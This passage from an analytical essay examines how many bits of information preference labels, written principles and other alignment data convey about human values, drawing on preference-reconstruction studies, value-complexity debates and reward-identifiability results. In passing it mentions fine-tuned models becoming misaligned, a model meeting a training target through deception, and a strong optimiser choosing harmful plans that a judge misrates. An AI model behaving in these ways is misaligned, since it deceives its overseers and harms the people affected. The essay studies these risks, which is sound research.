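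The reverse change, realigning a misaligned model, is more relevant to alignment, but the evidence for it is weaker. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of sound financial advice could realign a misaligned model, and that the realigned model then resisted further bad training. But the sound advice was much longer than the risky advice. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. The misaligned models also showed no strong change on StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. These results make it doubtful that such an adapter changes something as general as a model's values, rather than its behaviour on one type of question.

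Direct measurements of the shortest program or update that reaches a given score on a test of values are hard to find. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 0.017 to 0.019 bits per step of interaction, but this is how much faster the ethical character of a model's behaviour becomes unpredictable without fine-tuning than with it. It is not the length of a program or update.

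The robot constitutions may come closest, although Sermanet and colleagues did not present them this way. A constitution in a prompt is the kind of program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured. The words "Do no harm" take up 80 bits even without compression, and they raised Gemini's score by about 10 points over "You Decide". The model had already been through post-training, so this figure has the same limitation as the 10,000 bits for maths. The score also measures how well the model recognises harmful instructions, and a model that recognises them may still carry them out.

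A proper measurement would need a carefully chosen test. On a fixed set of 1,100 yes/no questions, the complexity can't be much higher than 1,100 bits, since a program could just contain the answers. Task complexity also depends on the average score, so a program that behaves well in 999,999 situations out of a million counts as almost perfect, whatever it does in the last one. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues requires millions of bits because a capable AI may seek out the rare situations in which its objective is wrong. A few thousand bits could be enough to pass a test of values and still fall far short of that requirement.

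## How far preference datasets compress into written principles

Ten thousand preference labels may repeat the same few rules many times over. If they do, a short list of rules could replace them, because a language model that read the list could work out most of the labels for itself. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, proposed a way to find such a list. Constitutional AI starts with written principles and produces labels. Their method starts with labels and looks for the list c that maximises

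agreement(original labels, labels from model M when it reads c), where c has at most n principles

Compressing a preference dataset into a list of written principles is lossy. It saves space by giving up some accuracy, as shrinking a photo file removes fine detail. The length of the list is the rate, or the size of the compressed version, and the share of labels the model gets wrong is the loss.

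The method has five steps. First, a language model reads labelled pairs one at a time and proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many of these are near-duplicates, so the second step groups principles with similar meanings, and the third keeps one at random from each group. In the fourth step, the model applies each remaining principle to each pair and votes for one of the responses, or for neither if the principle is irrelevant. The fifth step discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or don't help predict the labels, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. The top n, usually five, form the list. A model then uses the list to predict labels, preferably on pairs that weren't used to produce it.

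The method can recover rules that a model would not guess. Findeis and colleagues made 30 labels from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 37.8% of the labels without a list of principles and 86.7% with one. When the list was made without the testing and filtering steps, the model matched 51.7%.

### How much comes from the labels

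Real preferences are harder to test because the model already shares many of them. The researchers used 65 of the 648 human-labelled pairs in AlpacaEval to produce a list of principles and another 65 to test it. They then repeated the experiment with every label flipped.

| Labels | GPT-4o without a list | GPT-4o with a list | GPT-4o without a list, every answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 68.5% | 28.0% |
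| Flipped | 26.9% | 66.4% | 72.3% |

On the original labels, the list slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model focused on the short list at the expense of its own more nuanced understanding. On the flipped labels, the list raised accuracy by almost 40 percentage points, but the instruction to reverse every answer, which takes one bit, raised it more. A large gain in accuracy therefore doesn't mean a list contains much information.

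The lists are more informative where people differ. One list was drawn from 30 PRISM choices made by participants in a region where people rated the model Mistral-7b unusually highly. It raised GPT-4o's agreement with those choices from 58.3% to 77.2%, but lowered its agreement with choices by a group from another region from 57.1% to 37.9%. The 77.2% is probably too high, because the researchers tested the list on the same 30 choices that produced it.

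Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) report much greater compression in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. Their method produced about 60 criteria in five groups from 70 preference pairs. With these criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs. They conclude that alignment signals are highly compressible.

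Seventy two-way labels hold at most 70 bits, far fewer than 60 written criteria contain, so most of the criteria's content must have come from the text of the pairs and from the language model that wrote the criteria. Qwen3-8B also scored about 74.4% without criteria. The result is good evidence that a capable model needs few labels to learn which of its existing standards to apply, but it gives little information about how many bits it would take to describe those standards to a reader that lacked them.

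Xie and colleagues also use an information measure, the coding rate, to decide which criteria to keep. The coding rate is higher when the criteria are more spread out in meaning, and the method stops adding criteria when the gain becomes too small. This removes repetition, but the coding rate doesn't depend on the labels, so a set of varied but useless criteria would score well. Excluding those depends on a separate check that each criterion explains the pair it came from.

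### Thirty principles and 0.07 bits

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested the approach more widely, using six language models with data from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. Each of the 18 combinations had 520 or 800 training labels. They also refined the method by discarding weak principles early and having a model rewrite borderline ones, using examples where each had succeeded or failed. The rewritten principles often include exceptions. One, for example, is to give concrete details unless the prompt asks for brevity.

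With 30 refined principles, the models recovered 65.5% of held-out labels on average, compared with 64.5% for unrefined ones. To choose the length of the list, the researchers predicted labels by majority vote across the principles. Accuracy improved only marginally after 20 to 30 principles, and on Chatbot Arena it fell beyond that point because weaker principles outvoted better ones. An ideal reader could ignore the weaker principles, so the drop comes from majority voting and doesn't mean longer lists contain less information.

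The accuracy can be converted into bits by treating the list and its reader as a noisy channel, one that transmits each label correctly 65.5% of the time. If both answers are equally common, each prediction carries

1 − H(0.655) = 1 − 0.93 = 0.07 bits

about the label. For 800 labels, that makes about 56 bits.

A strict test of compression also has to count the list. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* presents learning as compression, since any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. The description has to include the regularity itself:

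total length = length of the list + length of the labels given the list

The prompt for proposing principles allows up to 20 words for each. At six characters per word and one bit per character, 30 principles take up to 3,600 bits, a small fraction of the length of a constitution such as Claude's. The 800 labels take at most 800 bits without the list and about 744 bits with it, plus the 3,600 bits for the list itself. The list would reduce the total only if each principle fit into about two bits, or if the same list predicted more than 50,000 labels equally well. In experiments of this size, the lists are useful summaries for people but don't compress the labels.

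### Why the other 0.93 bits are not all noise

The 0.07 bits measure how well one reader predicts labels from one list, so the remaining 0.93 bits include the list's omissions and the reader's mistakes as well as the annotators' noise. A short list has to leave out considerations that matter in only a few pairs. On AlpacaEval, refined lists recovered 68% of the labels on average, while GPT-4o matched 72.6% without any list in the earlier experiment, though on different test pairs.

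The conversion also assumes, as it does for agreement rates, that every pair is equally difficult. If the predictions were 81% accurate on half of the pairs and guesses on the rest, and the reader knew which half each pair was in, the predictions would carry 0.15 bits per label, twice what the conversion gives.

Better evidence comes from comparing short descriptions with a trained reward model on the same labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, using measurable features of the responses. They convert each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input with a few features from a fixed set, then learns 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model looks at pairs where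 a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a simple statistical model uses the features to predict which response was preferred.

The researchers measure prediction with AUC, the probability that the model gives response A a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that A lost. Random guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model with three billion parameters averaged 0.766.

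| Dataset | 32 features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. The gap must be information in the labels that the features don't capture, because the reward model couldn't have predicted noise. This gap is very large on HH-RLHF. Using up to 128 features didn't improve the predictions, so the missing information is probably something this method can't represent. It may include how well a response suits its prompt, since the features describe only the responses. Adding information about how prompt and response interact helped a related model on HH-RLHF.

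These shares are based on AUC, which is not an information measure, so they are not shares of the bits. They also overstate how well the written descriptions could predict preferences, because the predictions use the numerical features. When an AI judge rated responses using only the descriptions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.33 with the features. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so the results cover mainly matters of taste and judgement.

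A feature can predict labels well and still reflect a preference the developer doesn't want. The strongest preference on Chatbot Arena was against refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were harmful. Flipping the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Lists from Inverse Constitutional AI missed this preference and tended to contain broader principles. Across five datasets, 28 of their 50 leading principles were statistically significant predictors, compared with 43 of 50 features.

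### The same list can produce different decisions

A list of principles rarely explains what to do when two of them conflict. If one favours detail and another favours brevity, the reader has to decide which matters more in each case. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should evaluate a list together with the procedure that applies it. They compared an AI judge that read the whole list with a majority vote across the individual principles, and compared the votes different models gave on the same principle.

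| Comparison | Agreement, unrefined principles | Agreement, refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Votes by two different models | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| Votes by one model in repeated runs | 80.5% | – |

With unrefined principles, the AI judge and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs. The judge was accurate on 64.5% of pairs and the vote on 60.7%, and some of the judge's advantage probably came from preferences the model already had. With refined principles, the accuracy gap shrank to less than one point. If their errors were independent, two procedures this accurate would agree only about 53% to 55% of the time. The judge and the vote agreed more often than that, so the list still has a considerable influence, or the two procedures share the same model's biases.

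Inconsistency within models accounts for most of the 27.8% disagreement between different models, since even a single model changed its vote in 19.5% of cases. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 79.9% of votes on unrefined principles, about as often as a model agreed with itself. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed on only 65% to 67%. Capable models may therefore interpret principles in much the same way, but a bit count for a list of principles is still valid only for a particular reader.

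The labels don't determine a single list of principles either. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini produced lists that recovered 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-out labels. DeepSeek's list included understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. A developer who trained a new model on one of these lists could get different behaviour depending on which they chose, even though both recover the labels about equally well.

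### What reasons add to choices

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a single comparison. A user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both responses politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one. A model given only this choice might infer a preference for detail, but the annotator's written reasons were about tone. The shorter response had asked the user to rephrase the question in English, which seemed dismissive.

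If O is the objective, X the prompt and responses, Y the label and R the written reason, the information they provide divides into two parts:

I(O;Y,R|X) = I(O;Y|X) + I(O;R|X,Y)

The last term is the information the reason adds once the choice is known. If detail and tone are equally likely explanations of the choice, a reliable reason that identifies the right one adds one bit. This can happen even when the label was entirely predictable and so carried no information.

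Scores on separate criteria have a similar advantage. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one can work out a preference from scores on a list of criteria but can't recover the scores from the preference. For example, if two criteria have equal weight, a response that meets both beats a response that meets only one, whichever one that is. The preference label is the same in either case, so it doesn't show which criterion the losing response failed.

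A reason for a preference adds new information only if it comes from the person who made the choice. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) had language models write explanations for existing labels. Training on these explanations reduced the number of comparisons needed by up to a factor of three. As with other synthetic data, the benefit must come from making existing information easier to learn.

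Annotators' explanations are imperfect too, since they may be brief or mistaken about what influenced the choice. Movva and colleagues checked 5,000 written explanations against the features active in each pair. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features therefore capture some of what annotators say they care about, though a match doesn't prove that the feature caused the choice.

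Bell and colleagues use such reasons in a method called Grounded Constitutional AI. A language model turns annotators' explanations into general principles, groups and summarises them, and scores each by how well it predicts the labels. These principles make up half of the final list. The other half comes from PRISM participants' statements about how AI should behave in general, because comparisons only capture preferences about ways the two responses differ. If models already refuse to help with violence, for example, annotators will rarely have reason to object to such help. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the explanations and 10.7% of the general statements.

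Of 51 people surveyed, 41 preferred the resulting ten principles to a list from Inverse Constitutional AI for their own use. All 70 written answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list, which suggests the general statements accounted for much of its appeal. The survey measured approval and didn't test a list based on reasons alone, so it is still unknown how many more labels such a list would predict.

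## Estimates of the size of human values

Knowing how many bits it takes to describe what people value would make it easier to judge how much a constitution or a set of labels conveys. Nobody has measured this, but several writers have made rough estimates, which range from less than two kilobytes to a terabyte. The estimates differ partly because the writers disagree about human values and partly because they make different assumptions about what the reader of the description already knows.

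### The complexity-of-value thesis

Most of the estimates come from a debate started by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a device that can bring about any outcome its user specifies but doesn't understand English. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and flings her into the air. When the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality. A person's judgements have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, because the brain is finite, but he sees no reason to expect it to be small.

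Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a page that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, states more exactly that the results will be unacceptable if developers give an AI a goal with a short description and the AI can't learn anything more from people. The thesis does not cover an AI that asks about ambiguous instructions, or one that models what people want and acts on it. The rules for learning values might be short even if the values are not, although the page adds that nobody yet knows a simple rule for turning observations of people into their true values. The thesis is therefore different from the claim that values are hard to convey to a system that already models people.

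Arbital supports the thesis with three claims: values consist of many independent facts, no simple principle summarises them, and leaving out a small part can ruin the result. For the first, it cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Pursuing happiness alone would not secure the others, because a powerful AI could maximise happiness without freedom by filling the world with brains set to maximum pleasure. The third claim is illustrated with a hypothetical complete description of worthwhile happiness that takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value, for instance if the missing bytes contained the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy the good life.

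The argument for the second claim is weaker. Arbital points out that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes will compress to 990 bytes. The true fraction is below one in 10²³, but it applies to strings picked at random. Almost all random strings of letters are incompressible too, yet English prose compresses to about an eighth of its length. Evolution and upbringing did not pick human values at random either, and they may have left patterns that allow a shorter description. Even at an eighth of its original length, that description would still be much longer than a slogan.

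A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the degree of complexity matters much, because people aren't ready to commit irrevocably to any exact specification, even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds. The reply is that complexity could cause trouble even in modest tasks. For example, a powerful AI asked to paint all the cars pink would also need the information that it shouldn't fill the galaxy with pink cars.

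In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky suggested that human values might amount to a few tens of thousands of bits, and used 13,333 bits as a stand-in. He was confident only that the number lies between a hundred and a billion, and considered the problem much the same anywhere in that range. For the sake of argument, he granted that people might supply the bits by answering 13,333 yes/no questions. At 0.40 bits per preference label, they would need at least 33,000 labels. The 13,333 bits are 1.7 kilobytes, less than a tenth of the estimated raw bits in Claude's constitution. Yudkowsky didn't derive the number, so it is best read as an illustration.

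### What the genome can hold

The human genome offers a firmer starting point because its size is known. According to Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025), one copy has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair can take four values, so it holds two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. People carry two copies, but the second adds little information because the two are nearly identical. The best general-purpose methods compress a single copy by about 25%, to roughly 4.6 billion bits. That size limits how much the genome can convey about human values, and much of the genome is about other things, such as building a liver.

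The limit is much lower if another person's genome is already available. People share nearly all their DNA, so the differences take up less than 120 million bits, or 15 megabytes. That figure leaves out everything people have in common, including any values they all inherit.

Some DNA has no known function, so the useful part may be much smaller than the whole. Dynomight guesses that 2% to 25% of a person's DNA would be enough to produce someone who looks and behaves the same, and puts this at 60 to 750 megabytes. The calculation converts DNA units into bits twice, so the correct range for those percentages is 30 to 375 megabytes.

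*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* recounts Yudkowsky's attempt to derive a tighter upper limit on the meaningful part of the genome from evolution. Natural selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them. Yudkowsky assumed that each death removes about one mutation. With one error per 100 million bases in each generation, selection could then maintain only about 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. A computer simulation contradicted this limit. The individuals that die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average, so one death can remove several. If mating is random and selection always eliminates the least fit, the limit is far above the actual size of the genome. The meaningful part could still be 25 megabytes or less, but this argument doesn't establish it.

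The genome's size limits how much information it can supply about human values. A commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, a forum post, objects that DNA is like a seed from which an organism grows, and that the process that interprets DNA is more complex than the DNA itself. The reply uses the example of *Minecraft*, a game that generates a whole landscape from a short seed. A player who wants an arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find it, so using a seed doesn't save any bits. Similarly, chemistry can turn a genome into an intricate brain, but unless chemistry favours human values over others, the genome has to supply the bits that select them.

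This reply works for inborn values, but people also acquire values from experience. Identical twins who grow up in different countries may disagree about religion, manners and loyalty, and their genomes can't explain the difference. If an adult's values v depend on a genome g and on experience e, then

K(v) ≤ K(g) + K(e) + constant

The genome limits only the information a person inherits, so an estimate of their values must also include what they retain from experience. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory tests that an adult retains roughly one to two billion bits. Adding this to the genome gives a rough ceiling of about eight billion bits, or one gigabyte, for one person's values. However, Landauer's tests covered material such as text and pictures, and emotional habits may add to the total.

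### Counting books

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts with the genome but concludes that it is of little practical use, because a computer would have to simulate whole societies of people to work out values from DNA. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it also allows a hypothetical program, described on Arbital, that is tiny but reruns evolution until it produces a species like humans, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species on the way. Arbital excludes such programs because nobody could run them and because running them would be monstrous.

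The LessWrong post therefore addresses the more practical question of how much information about people an AI of roughly human ability would need before anyone could trust it to keep learning without doing terrible harm. It gives a Fermi estimate, a calculation that aims only for the right order of magnitude.

The post's low estimate is about 100 megabytes, based on zookeepers, who keep animals of other species alive without sharing their instincts. It guesses that an AI could learn to do this for one species from ten thick books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine. It reaches the same figure for raising children. A handful of good parenting books, about 10 megabytes, can make a noticeable difference, so the total might be ten times that. The high estimate is 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte with plenty of illustrations, which allows for a hundred thick textbooks on each of a hundred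 subjects, such as medicine, sociology and ecology.

These totals are raw bits, and the books would compress well. A thousand pages of plain text have about three million characters. Compressed to one bit per character, the twenty books for zookeepers would take up 7.5 megabytes and the 10,000 textbooks less than 4 gigabytes. Most of the remaining information would be facts about the world, such as the correct dose of a drug, rather than what people want.

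The post also assumes a lot about its AI, which understands human language and can consult a language model to predict how people would react to its plans. Such a language model was probably trained on many of the textbooks. A comment at the top of the page makes this point, saying that human values are much less complex relative to a snapshot of the internet, and that this relative complexity is the more relevant quantity for systems trained on such data.

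A reading list shows how large the difference could be. If the AI has read a library of 100 million books that includes all 10,000 textbooks, identifying each textbook takes about 26.6 bits, so the whole list takes about 266,000 bits, or 33 kilobytes. The post suggests that developers could supply much of the material as a bibliography.

| Estimate | Size | What the reader already has |
|---|---|---|
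| Yudkowsky's illustrative figure | 1.7 kilobytes | Not specified |
| List of 10,000 textbooks | 33 kilobytes | The textbooks, and the ability to understand them |
| DNA needed to produce the same person (Dynomight, corrected) | 30 to 375 megabytes | Human biology, or a simulation of it |
| One copy of the genome | 775 megabytes | Human biology, or a simulation of it |
| Books for an AI (*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*) | 100 megabytes to 1 terabyte | Language, general knowledge and a way to predict people's reactions |

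The LessWrong post also disputes the claim that values are fragile. It argues that in most fields a few mistakes are deadly and most are minor, and teachers can cover the deadly ones first. In its thought experiment, humans discover the archives of an extinct alien species and decide to raise a new generation of its children. The humans would get many things wrong, but the children could complain, and the post argues that after some early failures the children would turn out reasonably well.

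That example depends on guardians who listen to complaints and want to correct their mistakes. Arbital's thesis is about an AI that can no longer learn from people, so both could be right. Having 99 per cent of a description of human values might be enough for an AI that is cautious and still learning, but disastrous if the AI acts on it without further correction.

### Do values pass through a narrow channel?

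Evolution could not encode a complete set of adult values in the genome, so it had to influence them through inborn drives such as hunger, fear and the desire for company. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that the brain has many specific cost functions, built by evolution, which train parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs. The essay draws on work by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a steering subsystem, which sends it reward signals.

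Some people infer that human values must be fairly simple, because they all had to pass through the genome, which holds limited information. If the brain's steering subsystem took 5,000 lines of code at 40 characters each, it would fill 200 kilobytes, almost 4,000 times smaller than one copy of the genome. An AI might then be able to work out people's innate drives by watching what they do.

A theorem that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004 seems to support this. If an expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, a learner can do nearly as well as the expert after watching on the order of k log k demonstrations. Going from 1,000 features to ten reduces that number about 200-fold. But the number is only an upper bound on how many demonstrations the learner needs, so the theorem doesn't show that complicated values are impossible to learn. The learner also needs to know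 the features in advance, and nobody has a list of them for human values.

A more basic objection is that a simple reward function doesn't limit the complexity of what a mind learns from it. Suppose children have an inborn desire for approval. This drive might take only a few bits to describe, but what they learn from it depends on what their parents, friends and neighbours approve of, and a full account of those customs could fill many books. In the inequality above, the narrow channel reduces K(g) but not K(e). Learners tend to prefer simple patterns, so a person's values are probably much simpler than the experiences that shaped them, but the size of the reward function doesn't determine how much simpler.

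A developer who copied the human reward function into an AI would therefore also have to give it something like a human upbringing. Human writing might supply part of this, since it records much of what people approve of and why.

### What language models changed

In 2023, GPT-4 could answer many ethical questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's researchers should therefore expect alignment to be easier than they had thought. He said they had expected trouble in writing down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and that developers could soon get such a function by asking a model. He did not claim that they had predicted AI would fail to understand human values. In his view, the complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn values, because nobody can program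 them by hand.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that his essay was about how many bits have to get into a system's preferences. He had always expected a superintelligence to know what people want, and predicting that someone would like their mother rescued alive takes only knowledge. Getting the system to act on that knowledge is a separate task, and accurate predictions don't show that this task is easy.

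Critics answered that models trained to follow instructions do more than predict. They usually carry out requests as the user intended, which suggests that training has put at least some of the bits into what guides their behaviour. One critic asked Yudkowsky whether his theory would still hold if a model matched a very capable remote worker, followed instructions as intended and let people shut it down. Another argued that models had come to understand values before becoming dangerous, so developers could use that understanding as a training target, but warned that a model might meet the target either by caring about those values or by deception.

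The two sides also apply different standards. Barnett considers it enough for a model to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and thinks it unreasonable to demand much more. That may be enough for everyday requests, but a strong optimiser is more likely to find plans that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge rates one in every 10,000 harmful plans above every good plan. If an AI considers a million harmful plans, about 100 of them will be misrated this way, and an AI that always picks the highest-rated plan will choose one of those.

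A program that judges as well as a person gives an upper bound on the complexity of that person's judgements, but the bounds from current models are too loose to show that human values are simple. Qwen3-8B, which scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2 with written criteria, has about 130 billion bits of weights at 16 bits each, roughly 20 times as many bits as one copy of the human genome.

Language models have reduced the conditional complexity, because a short message can pick out the concept the designer wants if the model already has it. But the model may also have similar concepts, such as what people say they want and what judges rate highly. These concepts agree in most ordinary situations, so examples from those situations do little to tell them apart. Arbital raised a similar worry that labelled data may contain nothing to settle the last 50 bytes in its 1,000-byte example.

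The same issue came up in the comments on *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a post about two papers for a January 2026 conference, one of which gives lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment. A commenter suggested that human values could be large and fragile but almost entirely deducible from pretraining data, so developers would only have to supply a pointer to them. The post's author replied that pretraining would still have to resolve the same ambiguity, so the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter agreed, but said that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, since 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text contain about 10¹⁵ bits. That is roughly the uncompressed size. At one to three bits per token, the text contains 30 to 90 trillion bits, still far more than any estimate in the table.

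Like Marklund and colleagues, the post's author counts all the information in the objective, but a developer planning a labelling budget cares only about the part that pretraining doesn't supply.

*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that conveying human intentions to a computer was impossible ten years ago but is now possible in plain English, because models have learned what words like "happiness" mean from how people use them. The post calls the problem tractable but not solved. Users can still trick models into ignoring their values, and models that remember only a short session are the easiest to align because their values don't have to last long. Developers also have to decide which values to convey, and a model's understanding of English doesn't settle that question.

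An AI might not need a full copy of human values to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AI motivations to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. An AI with strange motives might likewise behave well enough, although the essay calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives to stop a system smarter than people from seizing power. If an approximate match can be enough, the number of bits needed for safety could be well below the size of human values, and would depend on how much power the AI has and how often people can correct it.

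## Whether value content can be measured in bits at all

Estimates of the size of human values run from 1.7 kilobytes to a terabyte, a factor of about 600 million. Better measurements might narrow that range, but they may not be estimates of the same quantity. There are four reasons for doubt: the number of bits depends on who reads the message, people may have no definite objective for the message to describe, a count of bits ignores importance, and Shannon's theory leaves out meaning. Each objection has a good reply, but every reply leaves the number meaning less than it first seemed to.

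### No size without a reader

A description length depends on the computer that reads the description, and the figures for two computers can differ by up to the length of a program that makes one simulate the other. This difference hardly matters for very long strings, but alignment documents are short and the models that read them are very large. Making an ordinary computer read a constitution the way an eight-billion-parameter model does might require supplying the whole model, about 130 billion bits. Claude's constitution has at most about 200,000 raw bits. The limit is therefore too loose to be useful here, since it would let the two figures differ by 650,000 times the length of the document.

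Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention the extreme case of a language that assigns the code "0" to whichever object one favours. Something close to this happens in practice. Claude Opus 4.5 could recite most of a long document about its values when prompted with a few words. The same document may contain up to 200,000 new bits for a model that has never seen it. A developer who wanted to report a small number could therefore measure the document's information content relative to the first model.

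The best reply is to specify the reader and treat the result as a property of the reader and the message together. Usable information is defined this way, and Xu and colleagues show that it equals Shannon's mutual information when the reader has no limits. Specifying a limited reader also makes the quantity easier to estimate. The error then typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, whereas Shannon information is very hard to estimate for complicated data such as text.

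*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) applied this to preference labels, with the small language model T5-base as the reader. One of the datasets it used, SHP, pairs Reddit comments and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred, provided it was not posted later than the other.

| What T5-base could use | Usable bits per label |
|---|---|
| The text of both comments | 0.117 |
| Only the difference in length | 0.066 |
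| The text, beyond what the difference in length provides | 0.069 |
| The text, with the shorter comment repeated to equal length | 0.031 |

Length alone gives T5-base more than half of the information it can get from the full text. The second and third figures add up to 0.135 bits, more than the 0.117 for the text by itself. An ideal reader would gain nothing from seeing the difference in length next to the text, since it could count the words. T5-base apparently gained 0.018 bits, though the researchers' tolerance for error is 0.01.

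A score computed with one model can still be useful for training another. Zhang and colleagues used T5-base to find harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF with negative scores. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative score means the model predicts better when it ignores the text. They removed these pairs, about a fifth of the total, and trained the much larger Mistral-7B on the rest. Mistral-7B then gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 64.6% of test pairs, compared with 60.4% when trained on all the data and 60.7% when the researchers removed pairs at random. On UltraFeedback, the same filter removed almost half the data but raised this figure by only half a percentage point.

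Naming the reader means specifying the model, the surrounding software and, as the cheese experiment showed, what the model has already read. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, for example, does not count Python libraries. So the reply works, but it no longer supports any claim about the size of a document or dataset in itself. Even two capable models can disagree about what the same list of principles implies.

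### Is there a definite objective?

"Bits about the objective" presupposes an objective. Mindermann and Armstrong examine how far someone could infer one from behaviour, and they give the observer every advantage: the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. Call this complete pattern of behaviour π. The person's values are a reward function R, and a planner p turns values into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer has to find a pair for which

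p(R) = π

Someone who loses nearly every game of chess may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or want nothing in particular and move out of habit. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function.

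Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, but that doesn't help here. Start from the true pair. A short program can apply p to R and so compute π. Another short program can turn π into an empty explanation, in which the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward. Therefore

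K(empty explanation) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

Simplicity can't favour the true pair by more than that constant. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proof, that the true pair is much more complex than the empty one. The true pair has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a social security number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, choosing the simpler pair gives the wrong answer.

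Reversing both parts also leaves behaviour unchanged. A person who has the opposite values and always acts against them does exactly what the original person does, and takes about as long to describe. If an observer considers the two explanations equally likely, a complete record of behaviour provides zero bits about which is right. These results assume a language in which simple operations, such as changing a sign, take little code, so they too depend on the reader.

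Preference labels have the same symmetry. If two judges make independent errors and agree 75% of the time, they could each be right with probability 0.854 or each be right with probability 0.146. Their labels carry 0.40 bits in either case. The agreement rate is therefore not evidence that the judges are usually right, although everyone reasonably assumes they are.

Mindermann and Armstrong call premises like this one normative assumptions. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and often reach the same conclusion, so people must share such assumptions. They hope that a few of these assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest. I don't think this objection should stop anyone from counting bits, but it does mean that every count of bits about an objective depends on a premise that can't come from the feedback. Language models might learn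 the premise from text in which people explain each other's motives, although treating those explanations as sincere is another normative assumption.

Even when the assumptions about the judge are correct, some gaps remain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what stays unknown after an infinite amount of feedback. They group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. Feedback can identify the group but not the member, so

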